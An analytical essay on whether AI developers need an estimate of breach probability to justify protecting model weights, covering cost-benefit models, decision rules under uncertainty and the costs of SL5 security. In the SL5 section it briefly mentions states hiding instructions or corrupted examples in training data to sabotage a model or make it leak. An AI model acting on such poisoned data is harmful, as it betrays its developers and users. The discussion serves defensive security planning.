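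The case for the pandemic measures has firmer support because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. Nobody can make the same argument for protecting model weights until there is a record of thefts to count.

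The results also depend on whose losses are counted. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would cost more than the $646 billion it was worth to the United States. A coalition of countries could reasonably share the cost, although the probabilities would be the same.

### Whether protection works

At a breach probability of 0.5% and a loss of $1 trillion, the $0.5 billion protection has to stop one theft in ten to pay for itself. That is probably easy against criminals and ordinary insiders. With a seven-month lead and a $58 billion loss, however, the expected loss is only $0.29 billion a year, and even perfect protection would cost more than it saved.

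A determined state is harder to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of Anthropic's new safety policy, Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's drafting, calls the measures needed to stop the best-resourced states "extreme". He doubts that a company developing AI quickly could adopt them any time soon.

Weak protection against states matters more than it first appears, because *p* and *r* are unlikely to vary independently. If the true breach probability is 20%, the most likely reason is that a leading state badly wants the weights, and protection works worst against such a state. Suppose protection stops 80% of thefts when *p* is 0.5% but only 1% when *p* is 20%. It then reduces the yearly chance of theft by 0.4 percentage points in the low-risk case and by 0.2 points in the high-risk case. The argument's focus on the bottom of the range depends on the assumption that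 a higher *p* can only strengthen the case for protection, which is wrong when the attacker is a state that protection can't stop.

The argument also works only if protection costs little. If protection cost $5 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion, the break-even probability in the trillion-dollar example would be 0.625%, just above the floor. Maximal protection may cost more than that once the cost of delays is included.

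### Jones's model

Jones comes closest to making the argument formally, in a preliminary draft from January 2025. His subject is the risk that AI causes human extinction, not the risk of theft. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

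In his model, a typical person divides income each year between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Spending lowers the risk, but with diminishing returns and only down to a minimum:

risk after spending *x* = (1 − *φ*) × *δ* + *φ* × *δ* × e^(−*αx*)

Here *δ* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and *α* is how quickly spending removes that share. The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys as much in safety as it would in consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives:

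*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life

Jones estimates how much spending is justified by multiplying its effectiveness, the risk and the value of a life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and he sets it at 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Since 0.01 × 1% × 180 is 1.8%, spending about 1.8% of GDP a year looks justified on fairly low assumptions, with no weight given to future generations.

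The full model gives much larger numbers. At his central values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. He then changes one value at a time. Halving the risk to 0.5%, or halving the value of life, lowers the best level to 8.3%. Lengthening the period from ten years to 20 lowers it to 10.2%. It stays above 5% in every such case.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk varied between 0% and 2%, the removable share of it between 0% and 100%, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the period between five and 20 years. He also varied how much of the removable risk spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, from none to 99%. He repeated the runs with some weight on future people, and again with risks of up to 10%.

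| | Main version | Some weight on future people | Risks up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP a year | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs that justify at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs that justify no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is right in most cases, and under his assumptions that is correct. But in a third of the runs in his main version, the right amount is zero, and in fewer than 2% it is above zero but below 1%. Someone who knew only Jones's ranges could therefore gain a lot from learning more.

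In most of the runs with no spending, the risk is low and spending would do little to reduce it. Jones's simple test multiplies the number of years by the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, then by what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP. If the result is below one, the best choice is to spend nothing. At his central values the result is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. With everything else at its central value, this approximation gives a break-even probability of about a third of 1%, below which spending is not worthwhile. Jones's range for the risk starts at zero and includes values on both sides of that figure.

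His percentages don't carry over to model weights, because one per cent of American GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, far more than anyone proposes to spend on guarding them, and theft is only one of several ways AI could lead to a catastrophe. The structure of his argument still applies, since a big enough loss justifies some spending over a wide range of probabilities. But spending isn't justified when the probability is close enough to zero, and where it is justified, the best amount can still double when the risk doubles.

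### Acting because a danger "cannot be ruled out"

AI companies have already made decisions that resemble this argument. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had this ability.

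The protections included more than 100 new security controls, such as limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights and a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights. Anthropic kept the option of returning to the old protections if further tests showed they were sufficient.

OpenAI did something similar on 7 August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its controls, including protection and encryption of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*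 (2026) described the decision as slowing the model's release.

Both companies were unsure what their models could do, and their stated reasons did not include uncertainty about whether someone would steal the weights. Their doubt was about *L*, because losing Claude Opus 4 would do far less harm if it could not help anyone build a weapon, whatever the chance of theft. These decisions are good evidence that developers will add protection before they are sure of the danger, but almost no evidence about whether estimating *p* is useful.

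Doubt about a model's capability makes *p* matter more. If there is a 10% chance that a stolen model could cause $1 trillion of harm, and otherwise it could cause very little, the expected loss from a theft is $100 billion. The break-even probability for the $0.5 billion protection is then 0.625%, so the protection is worth buying if *p* is 1% but not if it is 0.5%. An argument that a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" therefore also needs a minimum probability that the capability is real.

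Anthropic's choice of which thieves to guard against also shows how much the loss depends on the thief. ASL-3 covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, because the company expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Even if theft by a state were quite likely, it might not justify protection against states if the state gained little from it.

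Both companies kept investigating after the protections were in place, with different results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that within four weeks, more tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. More than nine months after the ASL-3 decision, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a great deal of work, including a well-funded randomised controlled trial.

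Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for a situation in which a developer can't make a good case that the risk is low and can't convince others that it is high. He expects companies to stay in it for a long time. At ASL-3, taking precautions despite this uncertainty meant adding controls and security staff, which Anthropic could manage. The next levels, as people generally understood them, would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect was similar. He thought that if one company paused on evidence that persuaded few people outside it, the pause would look like a false alarm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause.

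## Deciding with a range of probabilities and very large losses

A developer in Karnofsky's grey zone still has to choose how much protection to buy. The earlier calculations assigned probabilities to different values of *p*, such as a 50% chance that it was 1%. Many people would refuse to assign such probabilities for weight theft, because no public evidence supports choosing 50% over 20%. Decision theorists have rules for this situation that require only the lowest and highest plausible values of *p*.

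In the earlier $10 billion case, protection costs $0.5 billion a year and stops 80% of thefts, and *p* is between 1% and 30%. The table shows the expected cost per year, which is the price of any protection plus the remaining expected loss.

| | *p* = 1% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0.10 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Protection | $0.52 billion | $1.10 billion |

### Rules that need no odds

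The least controversial rule is to pick an option that is best at every value of *p* in the range. The argument that any plausible probability is enough relies on this rule, which favours protection when the loss is $1 trillion. When the loss is $10 billion, neither option is best across the whole range, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. The rule also misleads when the range is too narrow: in the trillion-dollar case, someone who leaves out a defensible estimate of 0.01% will reach a confident conclusion that may be wrong.

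A cautious developer could choose the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost. That cost is $3 billion without protection and $1.1 billion with it, so the developer buys the protection. This rule amounts to assuming that *p* is 30%, which would justify paying up to $2.4 billion a year for the same protection. Its weakness is that one alarmed expert could raise this limit to $4 billion by persuading the board to extend the range to 50%, without any new evidence about thieves.

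Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is how much higher the expected cost of the developer's choice is than that of the best choice for the true value of *p*. Buying protection has the lower maximum regret, because buying when *p* is 1% leads to a regret of $0.42 billion, while going without when *p* is 30% leads to a regret of $1.9 billion.

When there are two options and their costs change linearly with *p*, minimising the largest regret always gives the same choice as assuming that *p* is at the midpoint of its range, here 15.5%. A developer that uses this rule to avoid putting odds on 1% and 30% therefore chooses as if each had a 50% chance.

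The regret rule also has an odd flaw, which is that adding an option the developer rejects can change its choice between the other two. If the protection costs $1.3 billion instead of $0.5 billion, the largest regret is $1.22 billion with protection and $1.10 billion without, so the developer goes without. If a supplier then offers perfect protection for $1.7 billion, the largest regret from buying it is $1.60 billion, so the developer rejects it. But the offer raises the regret of going without to $1.30 billion at *p* = 30%. That is more than the $1.22 billion for the original protection, so the developer now buys the original protection.

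Finally, the developer could ignore probability and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome without protection is a theft that costs $10 billion, and protection adds a $0.5 billion bill to that. Taken literally, this rule means rejecting the protection, because lowering the probability of theft doesn't count. Protection is the better option under this rule only if it makes theft impossible, and then the rule would justify spending almost $10 billion a year even if *p* were one in a billion.

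| Rule | Most the developer would pay per year |
|---|---|
| Buy only if protection is best at every *p* | $0.08 billion |
| Minimise the largest regret | $1.24 billion |
| Minimise the worst-case expected cost | $2.40 billion |
| Avoid the worst outcome, ignoring probability | Nothing, or almost $10 billion if protection stops every theft |

The regret and worst-case rules lead to the same decision at a price of $0.5 billion, so a board doesn't have to choose between them. At $2 billion they lead to different decisions, and which rule to use depends on how cautious the board wants to be.

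All these calculations treat *r* as fixed, but the highest values of *p* probably involve theft by a leading state, which protection is least likely to stop. If protection stops only 1% of thefts at the top of the range, the expected cost there is $3.47 billion with protection and $3 billion without. Protection is then the worse choice at both ends of the range, so even the most cautious developer should spend the money on something else.

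### Fear and precaution

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people tend to overlook how unlikely a risk is when it provokes strong emotion. In one experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%. In another, researchers vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and people would pay the same amount to remove it even when the risk varied tenfold.

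These experiments studied individuals facing personal risks, which is very different from a company setting its security budget. But *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* claims that companies and governments also neglect probability, partly because they have to respond to individuals who do.

A board that would buy the same protection whether the breach probability is 1% or 20% may have done the arithmetic, or it may just be frightened. An easy way to find out is to ask how low *p* would have to be before the board stopped paying. A frightened board probably has no answer, but one that has done the arithmetic can answer 0.0625% for a trillion-dollar loss and the $0.5 billion protection.

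Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, but he does not conclude that people should ignore worst cases. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* calls the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a developer stopped work until its weights were perfectly safe, a careless rival might take the lead.

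Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower principle for catastrophes and gives three reasons to take precautions against the worst case. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The third reason is the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

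His first reason is an argument for calculating expected losses properly, which still requires an estimate of *p*. The second might apply to companies as well as politicians, because companies pay for security long before anyone can see a benefit. Only the third supports a rule that doesn't use probabilities, and it weakens as the developer learns more about who is trying to steal its weights.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. Theft of weights is irreversible, and a developer could buy such an option by designing its next data centre so that it can add stronger protection quickly. However, the option is useful only if the developer gets a warning before the theft, and a state that steals weights quietly may give none.

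### Losses without a limit

The loss, *L*, has been a single number so far, but nobody knows how bad a catastrophe could be. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that this kind of uncertainty can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. His "dismal theorem" is about fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

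Weitzman, an economist, calculated how much consumption people should give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the distant future. The extra unit is worth most if climate change has left everyone poor by then, so the answer depends heavily on the worst futures. His argument has four steps:

- If future consumption is *C*, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures risk aversion and is plausibly about 2. As *C* approaches zero, this value grows without limit.
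- If the growth rate of consumption follows a bell curve of known width, ruin is so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit is finite.
- Nobody knows the width, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with fatter tails.
- In the new distribution, the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than the value of the extra unit rises. The average is therefore infinite, however many observations people have.

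Weitzman thinks the amount people should pay to avoid a catastrophe is finite, and he limits it by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. The amount then depends on how much society values its own survival. In his example, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid that risk. If it is worth 100 times current consumption, his formula gives 33%. More climate data would not show which multiple is right.

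He thinks the only legitimate way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. He also suggests that the theorem matters less where experience narrows down the probabilities, as with asteroids, because scientists know something about their orbits and past collisions. He lists "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers that might compare with climate change, but considers climate change more worrying.

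Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replies in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold. He illustrates the theorem with a building code that sets how far houses must stand from an earthquake fault. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might require 100 metres. Usually, planning for rarer earthquakes changes the distance less and less, so regulators can settle on a figure. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, and no code would ever be strict enough.

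Nordhaus shows that fat tails alone are not enough for this. In a simplified version of the theorem, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite whenever

risk aversion < 1 + *k*

where *k* is larger when extreme losses are rarer. He estimated *k* from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and from a second set of consumption disasters. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With *k* at 3, the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because no country in those years went through anything close to the end of civilisation. Weitzman's point was that ordinary disasters reveal little about extreme ones.

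Nordhaus's objection that the theorem assumes unrealistic human preferences is harder to answer. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid. Someone with the preferences Weitzman assumes would pay it however small the chance of a collision, even if it were one in 10^1,000,000. But societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

He also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect what anyone does, even if the damage they could do were unlimited. Similarly, if only a leading state could cause a trillion-dollar catastrophe with stolen model weights, and no available protection would stop that state, the size of that loss is irrelevant to the choice of protection.

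Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the form he had given them. Quiggin (2017) gives some support to those ideas. He left out fat tails, unlimited losses and any outcome with a probability of 1% or less, and still found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide emissions came from cases where the climate is unusually sensitive to them.

Something similar can happen with weights. Suppose that 99 thefts in 100 would cost $10 billion and the other one would cost $10 trillion. The average loss is about $110 billion, and the one catastrophe accounts for 91% of it. The break-even probability for the $0.5 billion protection is then about 0.57%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the break-even probability falls to about 0.06%. Even though the losses are finite, the guess about the worst case changes the break-even probability by a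 factor of nine.

### Pascal's mugging

If a larger loss can always make up for a lower probability, a person who decides by expected value is easy to exploit. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, illustrates this with a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises a reward tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet today. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, which is more than the one day Pascal would give up, and he hands over the wallet.

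Every quantity in the story is finite. Pascal loses because he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good, with no upper limit. However low a probability he names, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to outweigh it. Threats work the same way. A security salesman could tell a developer's board that without his product, stolen weights will lead to human extinction. If the board replies that the chance is one in a trillion, he can add to the loss all the people who would otherwise have lived in future centuries.

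One defence is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, as Nordhaus suggests for the asteroid. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out another in Bostrom's dialogue. Early on, Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres back from the mugger, but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000. If the chance of payment falls faster than the promised sum rises, larger promises have a lower expected value, and the mugger never objects to this.

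These defences work best against claims of magic. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is harder to dismiss as a liar because he asks for a pint of beer by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

Weight theft seems very different from Pascal's mugging at first. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Pascal's mugging is not really relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". That claim is about AI disasters in general, but a plausible range for theft, 0.5% to 20% a year, is not tiny either. The paper also answers people who would ignore such figures because they come from expert judgement. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

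However, *p* is only the chance of theft. The chance that protection prevents a catastrophe also depends on how likely a stolen model is to cause one, and on *r*. If *p* is 1%, one theft in ten leads to catastrophe and protection stops 80% of thefts, that chance is about one in 1,250 a year. People buy insurance against less likely events. If only one theft in 1,000 leads to catastrophe, and protection stops just 1% of thefts because the thief is a leading state, the chance is one in 10 million a year. Anyone who still wants to buy the protection has to justify it by the size of the catastrophe, much as the mugger does. Whether protecting weights is like a mugging therefore depends less on *p* than on *r* and the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe.

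### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A developer might try to show that its own breach probability is far below the plausible range. Suppose its analysts count six barriers protecting the weights and estimate that a thief has a one-in-ten chance a year of getting past each. Multiplying these chances gives an annual breach probability of one in a million. Even if a breach would cause a trillion-dollar loss, the expected loss is only $1 million a year, so spending another $500 million on protection looks far out of proportion.

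Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the board should not accept such a figure as it stands. The analysts have estimated the chance of theft if their analysis is sound. The board needs the overall chance:

P(theft) = P(theft if sound) × P(sound) + P(theft if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose analysts put the chance of theft at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis is flawed, and a 5% chance of theft if it is. The chance of theft with a flawed analysis is then 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. Adding the analysts' estimate barely changes this, so the total is also about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times their figure. If they worked for another year and lowered their estimate to one in 10 million, the total would hardly change.

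If a breach would cause a trillion-dollar loss, the $0.5 billion protection breaks even at a breach probability of one in 1,600. At one in 2,000, it is not quite worth buying. If the chance of a flaw were 2% instead of 1%, the breach probability would be about one in 1,000 and the developer should buy it, provided the protection still works in the cases the analysts overlooked. The board should therefore ask how the analysis could be wrong.

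A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Most such errors would not change a conclusion that a system is safe, so 11% is too high an estimate for the chance of a serious flaw.

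They divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The analysts' calculation is correct, since six one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a million. But their model assumes that the barriers fail independently, and a single bribed administrator might have permission to pass all six. American weapons designers made a similar modelling error in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. They understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

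Physicists have produced some of the lowest estimates for any disaster. Before an American particle collider started up, a safety analysis estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so finding a flaw doesn't mean that disaster was likely. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist has spoken of probabilities below 10^(−40), a number that no human argument is reliable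 enough to support.

Ord and colleagues accept that an error in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean the true probability is lower. If the analysts had put the breach probability at 5%, and it would be 20% if they were wrong, a 1% chance of error would raise the total only to 5.15%. But an estimate of one in a million has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any error would raise it. The correction therefore matters little for estimates within the plausible range but a great deal for claims far below it.

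The weakest input is the chance of theft if the analysis is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate. For colliders, there is almost nothing to base the equivalent estimate on. A developer can at least use the probability of theft it would have given before the analysis, which is where a figure like 5% comes from.

They also address the worry that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Weight theft does have plausible mechanisms, including the 38 attack routes that RAND listed.

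A second analysis can lower the overall breach probability if it is independent of the first. Suppose two teams use different methods, both estimate the breach probability at one in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then one in 10,000, and the overall breach probability falls from one in 2,000 to about six in a million. If both teams would make the same mistake, such as forgetting about the administrator, it stays at one in 2,000.

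## What maximal protection costs

The case for ignoring the breach probability depends on protection being cheap compared with the expected loss. Most of the examples so far have assumed that protection costs $0.5 billion a year, an invented figure. A modest cost is realistic for the middle of the security scale. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it reported that it had introduced its ASL-3 protections "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But it thought some protections at higher levels might be impossible unless companies or governments acted together.

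### What SL5 requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what maximal protection would involve. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known. The attackers have several years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. They might recruit employees, break into buildings or tamper with hardware before it arrives.

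The standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The group plans to prepare the slow parts early, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and staff, which take years to arrange.

A developer at SL5 would keep its weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of computers inside a larger research network. Neither the enclaves nor the larger network would connect to the internet. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

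If the weights take up two terabytes and the developer wants a thief to need a full year to copy them, data can leave the enclave at only about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 10,000 words of uncompressed text per second. If each copy of the model writes 40 words a second, about 250 copies can send out their work at once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. A larger model would also help, because its weights would take longer to copy at the same speed.

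The buildings would follow US rules for rooms where officials handle highly secret intelligence. They would have no windows unless safety codes required them, and shielding would stop electromagnetic signals from escaping. Staff would enter through double doors that admit one person at a time, and could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

AI chips would have to keep their memory private even from the computers that control them. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips did not meet this requirement because they relied on a separate processor to keep the memory private. Chipmakers have to add such features before they finish a design, so a developer can't buy them at short notice.

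All staff would fill in a long background disclosure modelled on the US government's form. People in more sensitive jobs would also attend interviews, report foreign contacts and accept closer monitoring. At least two authorised people would have to be in the areas that house the research network at all times.

### Whether anyone can build it

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. SecurityWeek also quotes RAND as saying that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

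That judgement still seems right. Anthropic repeated it in February 2026 to illustrate how hard the top levels are. In July, *AI Security Priorities* described the threat from states as more than any company can address alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

These opinions are not fully independent. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Three of his co-authors on that paper work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclosed that the paper's recommendations could expand the company's market. But a company that sells security has little reason to exaggerate how far its customers are from being able to buy it, so the conflict casts more doubt on the recommendations than on the judgment about SL5.

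Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to solve some problems. For example, a state could hide instructions or corrupted examples in the data that a developer brings in from outside, to sabotage the model or make it leak information. In the draft, they require developers to screen all such data but concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers.

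Some critics think security against leading states was never attainable. They argue that attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades, and that hardly any large computer system has withstood attack by a determined state. Some of RAND's experts agreed, though the claim is hard to test because so many state attacks stay secret.

Even achieving SL5 would leave a considerable risk. If it meant that nine out of ten top-priority operations failed over two years, each operation would still have about a 5% chance of theft per year.

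### Slower research and fewer customers

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars, and calls for the US government to own them and run them in partnership with companies. A $30 billion programme spread over ten years would cost $3 billion a year. Security would add less than that, because some of the money would buy computers and buildings that developers need anyway. But the figure leaves out losses from working more slowly.

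Much of the delay would come from routine work. Researchers need direct access to the weights to train a model, adjust it or study its inner workings. Today they can often type a command, look at the result and try something else. Inside a Weight Enclave, nobody could write code interactively, and every program would need testing and approval before it ran. Under a strict version of this rule, a second person would read every line. If reading code takes a quarter as long as writing it, the team would spend a fifth of its time on checking. Safety researchers who study a model's inner workings would lose that time too.

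People who favour strong security disagree about how many employees this would affect. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes policy researcher Dean Ball, who thinks top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Nevo replied that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

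Nevo's reply fits the Weight Enclaves better than it fits the rest of the draft standard, which came out about a year later. The draft puts every access point to the research network inside the high-security areas, which only staff with the highest clearance could enter without an escort. A company could keep its sales team outside, but a researcher who used the network every day would need either the highest clearance or a constant escort. Unless later versions relax this rule, SL5 would disrupt work for far more than a small group.

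Getting security clearances for enough people would also be difficult. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and a standard government background check can take months or years. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called American clearance procedures too slow for the industry. She also expected that dividing staff into groups that cannot share information, as intelligence agencies do, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Her task force is trying to design measures that AI companies could accept, so a later standard may burden them less than government practice would.

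Lost sales may be a larger cost. The draft allows no public access to anything on the SL5 network, so a developer could not sell access to a model over the internet while protecting that model at SL5. A developer that depends on such sales today would lose much of its income. Thiergart and colleagues think, perhaps rightly, that this will matter less once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because a model will then be worth more inside the company than outside it.

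Protection against states could require giving up even more. Karnofsky warns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that achieving it within about two years would mean a pause or something close to it. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would become capable enough to need such protection in that time. OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra in August 2026 shows that limited pauses are possible, but a pause of years would be a very different sacrifice.

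Karnofsky also worried about managers' attention. A company can hire more security staff, but its managers can only push so many projects at once. Anthropic worked hard on protecting its weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave, and he suspects it neglected many smaller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats.

### The case for preparing anyway

Advocates of SL5 argue that reaching it will take years, so waiting until a model is obviously worth a state's best efforts to steal it would be too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by IST, which hosts the task force, predicts that on the present path developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. She thought the SL5 effort was about three years late but still worthwhile, partly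 because even incomplete protection would make theft much more expensive.

Making theft more expensive is less useful against the attacker in the draft standard. If a state values a model at $50 billion, raising the cost of stealing it from $100 million to $1 billion won't deter that state. The higher cost might deter a poorer state, or delay a rich one by a few months.

Nevo has a better answer to the problem of slower progress. He recommends developing the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using all of them, which he argues would not in itself slow AI development. A developer would face the restrictions only if it later decided it needed them. On this view, Karnofsky is right that rushing to state-proof security would be close to a pause, but developers could avoid most of the rush by starting early.

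Even after preparing for SL5, a developer still has to decide when to switch and bear the cost of operating at that level. Under the draft standard, the developer would decide which models need SL5 based on their capabilities, which is a judgement about *L*. If switching costs billions of dollars a year, the developer also needs to know whether theft is likely enough to justify the expense.

Protecting the weights might also prevent less harm than expected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. A state that fails to copy the weights might steal the methods and train its own model. Training would take a great deal of computing power, which many thieves lack but the most capable states probably have.

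### Why the last step needs a number

As protection improves, further upgrades become much more expensive and there is less breach probability left to remove. Suppose a theft would cost society $1 trillion, and a developer can buy a basic upgrade and then a state-proof one. The basic upgrade costs $0.1 billion a year and lowers the breach probability from 5% to 2%. The state-proof upgrade costs $5 billion a year, including the cost of delay, and lowers it from 2% to 1%.

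| Upgrade | Breach probability | Reduction in expected loss per year | Cost per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5% to 2% | $30 billion | $0.1 billion | $29.9 billion |
| State-proof | 2% to 1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Both are worth buying. Now divide every probability by ten.

| Upgrade | Breach probability | Reduction in expected loss per year | Cost per year | Net benefit per year |
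|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.5% to 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| State-proof | 0.2% to 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion | −$4 billion |

The basic upgrade is still an easy choice unless the starting probability is below about 0.017%. The state-proof upgrade pays for itself only if the starting probability is above 2.5%. Informed people could defend any starting probability from 0.5% to 20%, so the argument that any plausible probability is enough to justify an upgrade holds only for the basic one.

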